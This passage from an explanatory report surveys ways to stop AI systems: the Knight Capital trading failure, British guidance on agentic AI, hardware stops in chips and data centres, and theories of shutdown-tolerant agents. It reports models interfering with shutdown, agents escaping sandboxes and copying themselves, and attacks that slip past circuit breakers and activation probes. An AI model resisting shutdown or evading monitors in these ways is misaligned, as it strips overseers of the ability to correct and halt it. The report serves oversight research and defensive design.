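A stop can be sound in all these respects and still come too late because people respond too slowly. On 1 August 2012, a fault at the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital caused its computers to send millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

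Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg, an older function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, the flag switched on Power Peg on the eighth server.

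Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them once it had filled the order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and never retested Power Peg. Its built-in software stop was therefore broken for seven years without anybody noticing. From 212 customer orders, the system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had unintentionally sold about $3.15 billion of others.

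Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, the system kept sending orders while the technology team looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses.

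Knight had a tool for monitoring its risk but hadn't linked it to order entry, so orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed its limits, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Quimbee's case summary for law students. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but its positions reached about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. If they had grown at a steady rate, an automatic stop would have acted in about a second. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so even a person who halted everything after five minutes would probably have saved most of the money.

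Because people react slowly, some stops should be automatic. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's reading of the order, says firms should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. OpenAI also wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. For cases that no automatic rule covers, someone on duty needs authority to stop the system before anyone knows the cause. Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx said in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone has to be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". A rehearsal will show whether staff can do this. If they begin by searching for the fault or asking who may give the order, they will probably do the same in an emergency.

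An ordinary software stop, linked to a limit the firm had already set, would have been enough to halt Knight's trading, because its computers did not resist being stopped. The case also shows the drawback of being able to deploy software quickly, since a firm can miss one server in eight when installing a new stop as easily as when installing new trading code.

### The British guidance of August 2026

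The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had acted outside their instructions. Graham Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC's main demand on stopping agents is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. The NCSC adds that ending the agent's program may not be enough, and that operators should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut its connection to the servers that run its model.

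Much of the NCSC's other advice makes such a stop harder to bypass. It tells organisations not to rely only on the safeguards inside a model or on written instructions to it. On long tasks, an agent may lose an instruction when its software condenses the record of earlier work to save space. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions its task requires. Credentials should last as short a time as possible. A proxy, a program that passes on the agent's requests, can add the credentials so that the agent never holds them. An operator can then revoke access at the proxy without finding every copy of a password.

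The NCSC wants every agent to run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the agent can use. It ranks network restrictions in four levels, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running on the organisation's own machines. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also recommends separating the agent from its supporting infrastructure and from the servers that run the model. This separation limits what the agent can reach if it finds a weakness in its sandbox and escapes.

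Two other recommendations address slow human responses. Organisations can begin by running agents only in office hours, when staff are watching, and allow nights and weekends once the controls have proved reliable. They should also make it easy for outsiders to tell whose agent is contacting them, because the victim of a runaway agent may notice the problem before the owner does and needs to know whom to ask to stop it.

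Mitiga's Ariel Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises American agencies for omitting identity and access tokens from the practices they published in October. The criticism is fair, because an organisation that ends a program without revoking its tokens has stopped only part of what the agent started. The British advice covers both steps, but its weakness is that it uses the word "immediately" without giving a time limit. A specification for a stop should set a limit based on the harm the agent could do.

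The NCSC also asks how much autonomy an agent needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC helped to write, goes a little further, suggesting that organisations consider other ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping those with little value. An ordinary script that can make only one kind of payment is much easier to stop than an agent with access to the whole account.

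### Testing a vendor's claims

Commercial products combine several of these layers. CrowdStrike says its AI Kill Switch blocks relaunches and cuts network access. If it does, it stops the agent from restarting automatically on the machines it covers, and a script the agent left there can do little without a network. A buyer would still need to know whether it revokes the agent's credentials, what happens on machines where it is not installed, and whether an agent with administrator rights could remove it.

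Digitalisation World's *Stopping AI agents from running riot* promotes a different approach called "air gap on demand". When a customer's security software detects an agent departing from its purpose, the system physically disconnects the network without waiting for a person to decide. The article's description of this as an absolute response is a sales claim. A physical break does avoid the problem of firewalls that leave existing connections open. But software still decides when to make the break, so the system won't respond to anything the software misses and will disconnect the network on false alarms. The break also disconnects everything else on the same line and leaves the agent running on its own machine.

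A buyer can test either kind of product with what Homeland Security News Wire calls a stand-down drill. The buyer orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends running the drill with agents working together, and withholding access to real systems until they pass.

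## Stops built into chips and data-centre power

An agent that takes control of a server may be able to defeat every software stop on it, but it can't close a circuit breaker that a person has opened by hand. Stops in power supplies and chips rely on this difference.

### The emergency power-off

The oldest of these stops is the emergency power-off, a button in or near a computer room that cuts power to all the equipment inside. It is meant to protect people. Firefighters can use it to avoid spraying water on live equipment, and someone whose colleague is getting an electric shock can cut the power without looking for the right breaker.

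Pressing the button opens the breakers that feed the servers, storage and network equipment. It also stops the air conditioning, which would otherwise spread smoke. This is a category 0 stop, so programs get no warning and lose whatever they held only in memory.

Cutting the mains supply to a large data centre would probably not stop an AI system inside it. Most such sites have batteries that take over at once, and generators that start soon afterwards and run for as long as someone delivers fuel. An emergency power-off therefore has to break the circuit between the backup supply and the servers.

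In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code relaxes some wiring requirements for computer rooms, such as those for cables under a raised floor, if the room meets several conditions. One condition is a control that disconnects the computers, their air conditioning and the batteries of any backup supply in the room. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring rules doesn't need this control. The code also exempts some critical sites that have an approved shutdown procedure and qualified staff always on hand. A data centre may therefore have no such control.

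Operators have good reason to want the exemption. In January 2005, somebody accidentally pressed the button at the data centre that housed the blogging site LiveJournal, and the site took about a day to recover. In April 2007, a contractor in a dispute with his employer deliberately pressed the one at California's electricity grid operator, cutting it off from the energy market. Nobody appears to publish a full count of such events.

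The fear of nuisance trips also affects the wiring. Many emergency power-offs use a shunt trip, a coil that opens the breaker when current flows through it. A loose wire can therefore disable the button unnoticed, unlike with the fail-safe wiring on a factory machine. Regular tests would reveal the fault, but a full test shuts down the room.

A power-off button is a strong way to stop an AI system in a single room, because it doesn't need the system's cooperation and software can't undo it. But a large AI data centre has many rooms on separate circuits, and disconnecting them all at once can disturb the electricity grid. In July 2024, a power-line fault in northern Virginia caused dozens of data centres to switch to backup power at the same time. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds, and its operators had to bring the voltage back down.

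The button also cuts power to every other customer in the room. Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told USA Today that if the people in charge of a kill switch aren't liable for the damage they could have prevented, it may never be rational for them to use it.

### A signed stop command

A stop inside the chip can halt only the processors that run the model, while the storage, cooling and logs stay on.

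In one design, a monitor on separate equipment writes a stop message, adds a number that goes up each time, and uses a secret key to calculate an authentication code for the message. A small circuit on the chip holds the same key and checks the code. If the code is correct and the number is higher than the last one accepted, the circuit switches off the chip's computing units. The code prevents outsiders from forging a stop message, and the number, known as a replay counter, prevents them from reusing a recorded one.

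In a Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) implemented this design in hardware-description code, which engineers use to generate a chip's circuits. The circuit checks the data the chip writes to memory for a 64-byte message, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe. Forzani verified the code on two graphics processing unit (GPU) designs, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. The circuit accepted valid messages, rejected repeated ones, and switched computing off and on correctly.

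Authenticating a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or about 0.9 microseconds at 1.5 GHz. This delay is negligible compared with the half-hour people may take to decide on a stop. Manufacturers care more about cost, which is tiny because the authentication circuit occupies less than a millionth of the GPU's area. But Forzani did not have a chip made or test the design against a capable adversary, so the design's security is unproven.

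The message also has to reach the chip. If it travels through software that the model can influence, the model might be able to block it. Forzani tried disguising the message as ordinary sentences, but found that statistical analysis could detect the disguised messages. A separate wire from the monitor to the chip would remove the need for a disguise, but every server would need its own wire.

A buyer should also ask whether stopping and restarting use different commands. If the same command does both, an operator who sends it twice to be safe will turn the chip back on. The chip also has to store its stopped state, or anyone could clear the stop by switching the power off and on.

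In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing a chip by restricting its memory instead of shutting the whole chip down, which also halts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. A language model first reads its prompt and then writes its answer piece by piece, and the two phases depend on memory in different ways. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, reducing one dimension of the main on-chip cache to an eighth cut reading speed by 80% but barely affected writing. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond cut writing speed by 80% but barely affected reading. A throttle for agents would therefore need both restrictions.

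The slowdown settles within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, or about 3 to 53 microseconds at 1.5 GHz. Slowing an agent to a fifth of its normal speed gives investigators more time, but it is little use if a single action can do the harm. Ma and Forzani assume, but their simulations don't test, that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the chip's circuits. In another Princeton thesis, *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) designed a circuit for a related throttle that turns off some of the memory banks a GPU core uses to share data.

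### An operating licence

The other design resembles Nitzberg's suggestion for data centres, because the chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads thousands of small circuits called security blocks across the chip. Each one controls something the chip can't work without, such as part of its addition logic or a switch that routes data. A block works as follows:

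1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the logic it controls doesn't run.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
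5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. When none is left, the block halts its logic until it receives another licence.

Like the replay counter, the random number prevents old licences from being reused. It is 128 bits long, so the chance that an old licence will match a new request is negligible. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them.

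A second option is to put the checks in a single guard processor inside a sealed enclosure. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this is easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. A third option is to adapt the performance counters already in AI chips. Ansari considers this the cheapest but weakest option, because firmware can access the counters, which were designed for debugging.

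The chip can run at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely when its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for both, and Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which the chip falls back to 1% of its performance, which is enough for an engineer to find a fault. But 10,000 chips at 1% can still do as much computing as 100 at full speed, so the fallback is less safe for a large cluster than for one chip.

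### When the signal is lost

The two designs behave in opposite ways when communication fails.

| | Signed stop command | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|
| No signal arrives | The chip keeps running | The chip stops once its allowance runs out |
| Time to stop | About a microsecond after the order arrives | Up to the full length of the licence |
| Chip in an unknown place | The order may never reach it | The chip stops without an order |
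| Someone steals the key | The thief can stop chips | The thief can keep chips running |
| Someone destroys the key | Nobody can stop the chips | All the chips eventually stop |

Only the licence is fail-safe. Petrie chose it because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown location. Smugglers can easily block a stop order, but they need the key to produce a valid licence.

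But the licence is a poor emergency stop. Petrie suggests that licences should last long enough to restore communication after a network failure, perhaps for days. With a three-day licence, the authoriser may have to wait that long for the chip to stop. In the July incident, the agents began compromising Hugging Face three days after they gained internet access. Each licence also limits operations instead of hours, so a chip running at half speed can run for twice as long.

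Shorter licences involve the same trade-off as short-lived access tokens, but on a much larger scale. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewed twice a day, would need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

A designer could combine a remote stop with expiring licences by adding a signed command that sets a chip's allowance to zero. Chips that received the command would stop almost immediately, and the rest would stop when their licences ran out. The allowance starts at zero whenever a chip is switched on, so switching it off and on again would not clear the stop.

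### From the 2024 proposals to late 2026

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. According to Axios, CNAS said that versions of the technology already existed but needed hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all of those chips included it.

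The other proposal came from a paper on computing power and AI governance by researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes the paper's argument that hardware is a good point of control because it is easy to detect and only a few companies make it. The paper suggested that regulators could shut down chips remotely or let their licences lapse, and that chips could disable themselves if tampered with. Ansari quotes its description of remote enforcement through hardware as "highly speculative" and "unproven".

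CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Even if work had begun in January 2024, the chips would not be widely used until sometime between mid-2029 and early 2032.

Progress since then has been modest. In April 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and rated off-switches in chips as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. Forzani's thesis, finished the same month, adds verified code for one design, but this is still some way from a prototype chip.

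American legislation has focused on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill, passed a House committee 42–0 in March 2026. That version required neither location tracking nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that signals verifying a chip's location are one of several methods that would satisfy the bill, and periodic inspections are another. In November, Congress was considering whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

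The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. His account is about tracking and doesn't show that Nvidia could build a secure off-switch.

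### Nvidia's Sentry

The hardware stop closest to ordinary use in late 2026 is Nvidia's Sentry, which runs outside the GPU. Nvidia launched it on 28 September, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4 data processing unit, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes one Nvidia design in which this unit is on the path between the agent and its model. Sentry can therefore cut the agent off from its model without help from the computer the agent runs on.

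Sentry works alongside OpenShell, software that runs each agent in a sandbox. If an agent tries to break out, Sentry is supposed to quarantine it. Nvidia says this takes milliseconds, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*. The article describes the product as a safety net and not a universal off switch.

Sentry has its own processor and doesn't depend on the server's operating system, so it should keep working after an agent has taken over the server. Its security still depends on who can update its software and change its rules. Because Sentry inspects communications, it is probably weaker against an agent that damages files on the machine the agent runs on. A buyer should test whether traffic stops or passes unchecked when the unit fails.

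The company that runs the agents writes Sentry's rules. According to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, Sentry's reliability depends on those rules and on whether the monitoring recognises harmful behaviour, and it is an open question whether Sentry can catch everything.

### Objections to a switch in the chip

Nvidia opposes putting a kill switch in the GPU itself. In the company's public statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber says such a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt those as well as AI systems. Reber compares the idea to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip.

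The comparison with the Clipper Chip is only partly fair. A stop circuit doesn't have to give anyone access to data, and a law could restrict it to chips made for AI data centres, which would exclude the scanners. But the Clipper Chip does show that experts can make mistakes in a mechanism that is hard to replace once it is in millions of chips. Reber also objects to controls that the owner can't refuse. Proponents of licensing disagree, because a licence is meant to work even if the owner objects. Sentry is compatible with Nvidia's position because the owner controls it.

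Both designs are vulnerable to key theft. The circuit in Forzani's thesis stores a secret key, so somebody who extracted it from a chip could forge orders to that chip and any others with the same key. Petrie's design puts only a public key on the chip, which can check licences but not create them, so a thief would have to steal the authoriser's private key. Petrie recommends storing the private key in specialised hardware, requiring several parties to cooperate to use it, and giving each batch of chips a different key. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 5% of the chips. Backups in several places protect against losing a key, but each extra copy could also be stolen.

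Whoever holds the keys might also abuse them. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). Nvidia denies that its chips can do this, but the episode shows that even a suspected switch can harm sales. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets another country disable their chips, and so rates remote shutdown as politically speculative.

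The usual reply is to divide the authority among several governments, but requiring more signatures makes theft harder and a shutdown easier. If *k* out of *n* governments must sign each licence, a thief needs *k* keys to run chips without permission, while *n* − *k* + 1 governments can stop the chips by refusing to sign. If there are five governments and all must sign, theft is very difficult, but any one of them can shut everything down. If only three must sign, a thief needs three keys, and three governments must refuse in order to stop the chips. Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

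Manufacturers can't add circuits to chips they have already sold, but new firmware might help. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that existing chips with the right security features, which Nvidia's H100 appeared to have, could support licensing within a year. Physical attacks on the firmware might succeed, but they could require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Installation is a larger problem, because an owner who doesn't want a licence has good reason to refuse the new firmware. The proposal would therefore work best for chips that haven't been shipped or that belong to cooperative cloud companies.

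Someone could also tamper with the stop during design or manufacture. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then dismantling and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If 1% of chips had been altered and examiners could always spot the change, a sample of 300 would give them about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. A flaw in the master design would be in every chip, so examining more chips would help little, and detection would depend on whether the examiners recognised the flaw.

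These defences are meant to prevent large-scale misuse. Petrie aims to protect groups of more than 10,000 chips, mainly against a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars, and treats a government with physical access to the chips as a harder case. Ansari argues that no chip can be completely tamper-proof, so the realistic aim is to make tampering detectable, as nuclear inspectors do.

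### Copies at other sites

Stopping an AI system at one site leaves any copies elsewhere running, and a rogue system trying to avoid shutdown could make more, as Vox points out. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in about 13 minutes. An operator who needs an hour to respond to an alert can't assume that the model is still in only one place.

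In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic options for governments if a rogue AI had spread around the world and posed a catastrophic threat: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI sent to fight the rogue system. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), none is reliable, and each could cause severe collateral damage.

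An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable computers would also damage the electricity grid that hospitals and water companies depend on, and some shielded equipment would survive. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, so nobody can switch it all off. Disconnecting those networks would isolate the copies of a rogue AI from one another, but each would keep running wherever it had power. An AI built to hunt the rogue system would have to find every copy, and its operators would need a way to stop it too.

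Licensed chips would do much less damage, because a copy of the model on a hidden server would stop when the chips' licence ran out. But this works only if nearly every chip that can run the model needs a licence, and each unlicensed chip sold in the meantime makes that harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres that governments can find.

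## Stops built into the model

None of the stops described so far can reach a copy of a model running on somebody else's unlicensed chips. Only a stop that is copied along with the weights could still work there. People call three different mechanisms of this kind "internal": a trained tendency to halt on request, an interrupt that stops the output when the activations show a pattern linked to harm, and weights that work only with a secret key.

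Only trained willingness to shut down depends on the model cooperating. An interrupt, if it works, ends the output whatever the model would have written, and a model without its key can't compute anything useful. Both still depend on who has the weights, since that person can remove an interrupt or copy the weights once they're unlocked.

Most of the theory is about whether a system will accept being stopped. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) set the aim, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists its four requirements. The system should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. A factory motor needs none of this because it can't interfere with its own stop button, but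 an agent that picks actions to reach a goal might interfere, because it won't reach the goal if it is stopped.

### How interruptions bias learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then the operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside walking time, work outside averages 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator only wanted to keep it dry. If the robot could block the shutdown, it might learn to do that instead, because that would also earn it more reward.

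They call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up learning the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, however often people have interrupted it so far. Whether an algorithm has this property can depend on a single term. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After every step they move the relevant value towards a target:

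Q-learning: *r* + γ × (highest Q available in the new state)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × (Q of the action the agent actually takes in the new state)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The Q-learning update is calculated as if the agent will take the best action next, even if an operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the forced action, so the reward lost to an interruption lowers the estimated value of going anywhere that interruptions happen.

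Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a small example. An agent can stay in one place and earn a reward of 0.9 a step, or move back and forth between two places and earn 1 a step. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If operators interrupt at least half of the agent's visits to the second place, and it earns nothing on those steps, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the first place, where nobody can interrupt it. Q-learning still values moving at 2 and keeps moving. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen itself.

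The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps exploring. Constant interruptions could prevent that, so the method makes the agent ignore some button presses, though fewer as training goes on. In the proof for the paper's most general agent, a press works with probability 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) at step *t*, so after a million steps the agent would still ignore about 7 presses in 100. The method keeps interruptions from spoiling the training, but the machine still needs a separate emergency stop.

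It is also unclear how far the result extends to current AI agents. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) reports that these methods are not safely interruptible by default, though a simple modification sometimes makes them so.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, propose hiding the interruption from the agent. Pressing the button switches the robot's sensors and motor commands to a simulation, where it goes on earning reward while the operator steers the real machine to safety. In their grid world, a simple board of squares, an agent earned 9,967 points in a trial without interruptions and 5,655 once a simulated human began pressing the button. An agent that could disable the button would therefore gain substantial reward by doing so. The simulation removes the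 loss, but only if the agent can't distinguish it from reality. A convincing simulation is much harder to build for an agent that reads email and browses the web than for one in a grid world.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility stops an agent from learning to resist interruption. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In the paper's model, the robot aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

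Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The robot's options have these expected values:

- Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to a perfect human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is best because the human blocks the action exactly when it is harmful. If the human instead makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*. Deferring then beats acting only when *e* is below 0.4.

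The 0.4 follows from a general rule. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring beats acting as long as the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure should therefore overrule anyone who errs more than once in 100 decisions. But if the possible loss is 500 instead of 10, the same robot should defer to a human who is wrong up to about a third of the time.

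Later work supports the role of uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too certain of what the human wants and also knows that the human is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfect human, a robot will disable its off switch unless it is uncertain. But deferring isn't always right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where an off switch would be irresponsible.

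The model's weakness is its assumption that the robot already aims at the human's good and is honest about its own uncertainty. A programmer can write both traits into a toy model, but in a language model they have to come from training, and it is uncertain whether they do. As a robot learns, it also becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. Thorstad is more optimistic because a request to stop is itself evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent with even a moderate regard for people's wishes might comply. This is a fair point about agents with such regard, but kill switches are needed most for agents that lack it.

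### Utility indifference

Another approach is to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. In the version that Soares and his co-authors analysed, the agent pursues one goal until somebody presses the button, and then its goal is to shut down. The designer adds a compensation to the value of the second goal so that both are worth the same to the agent. If the agent expects a value of 100 from carrying on and 20 from shutting down, the compensation is 80. The agent then gains nothing by preventing a press or by causing one.

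The compensation has to be exact. At 75, the agent gains 5 by preventing the press, and at 85 it gains 5 by getting itself stopped. Riedl and Harrison point out that the right amount is hard to calculate for a learning agent, and that the agent must also receive it in the right situations.

The main objection, from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that this design can at best make an agent indifferent. An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the stop button. If it needed copper wire and the nearest piece ran to the stop circuit, it would take that piece.

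Even a small penalty for tampering should be enough to deter an agent that gains nothing from a broken stop button, and people can do the repairs. This works well for a robot with one physical button, but less well for an agent that writes software and starts other agents, because the penalty would have to cover every way of weakening the stop and every helper that might do it.

### Incomplete preferences

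The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further and proposes giving the agent no preference between being stopped early and being stopped late, where preferring one means consistently choosing it over the other. His reason is a theorem that Thorstad sets out, which rests on six assumptions about how an agent chooses. Under those assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press of the shutdown button if it prefers what it expects without the press to what it expects with it. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause a press.

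Under Thornley's rule, the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, an agent that collects coins prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one, but it has no preference between either of these and a long run with five coins.

Having no ranking between short and long runs is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a short run with one coin and a long run with five, and prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one. To be consistent, it must then prefer the short run with two coins to the long run with five, so it has a reason to get itself stopped early. If it has no ranking between short and long runs, an extra coin on one side doesn't create a preference. Economists call preferences with gaps like this incomplete. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean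 Utilities* (2025) adds that the agent's preferences about its tasks and its preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to follow Thornley's rule in grid worlds with coins and a button that lengthens the run. Their reward encourages the agent to choose between the available lengths at random. As Thorstad describes it, they used two scores. The first, Neutrality, measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices:

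Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) × log₂ Pr(*l*)

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. The other score, Usefulness, is the share of the available coins that the agent collects in a run of whatever length it gets. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that neutrality reduces performance too much. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, an ordinary agent lengthens the run and collects 100. A neutral agent lengthens it half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum Usefulness score. The loss has no upper limit, because the grid's designer can put any number of coins in the long run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

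The natural reply is that the rule worsens the agent's performance only where the agent would do better by prolonging its own run, which is the behaviour the rule is meant to suppress. This seems right when the operator sets the task's length. It is less convincing when the job requires the agent to keep itself running, as with a delivery robot that has to recharge before its battery runs out.

### What trained models do when told to stop

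Developers can't write any of these goals directly into a language model, so researchers have to measure how reliably it allows shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who reported some of the shutdown interference mentioned earlier, also tested whether instructions would prevent it. According to Thorstad, a plain instruction to allow the shutdown reduced interference to 0% of trials for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

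Thorstad takes this as a sign that the requests were unclear, and he notes that the test used a single harmless task. He is probably right that the test provides little evidence about catastrophes. But compliance that depends so heavily on wording is already a problem for anyone specifying a stop. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may comply more or less often.

### Interrupts in the activations

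An activation-level interrupt doesn't wait for a request. The best-known example is the "circuit breaker" of Andy Zou and colleagues (2024), who described it in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They wanted to stop a model from producing harmful text even when a user had tricked it into trying. The training works like this:

1. Collect one set of harmful texts and one set of harmless texts.
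2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
3. On the harmful texts, adjust the model until its activations no longer resemble those of the frozen copy.
4. On the harmless texts, penalise any difference from the frozen copy.

When the adjusted model starts to produce something harmful, its activations diverge from their usual path and its output breaks down, often into nonsense. On two small open models, the method cut the average success rate of a range of attacks by about 90%.

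Circuit breaking has not held up well against attackers who know about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Testing against only a fixed set of known attacks therefore makes defences look stronger than they are.

A simpler variant leaves the model unchanged. Ordinary software outside the model reads its activations with a small classifier, called a probe, and halts the output if the probe finds a suspicious pattern. The operator can replace a probe in minutes. But Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) that a model can produce harmful output with activations that a probe classifies as normal.

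Neither version is quite a kill switch, because both respond to a type of content and give an operator no way to stop an agent for other reasons. Nonsense output also doesn't shut down the agent's harness, which may simply prompt the model again. An interrupt should therefore send an alert to a stop mechanism outside the model.

### Weights that need a key

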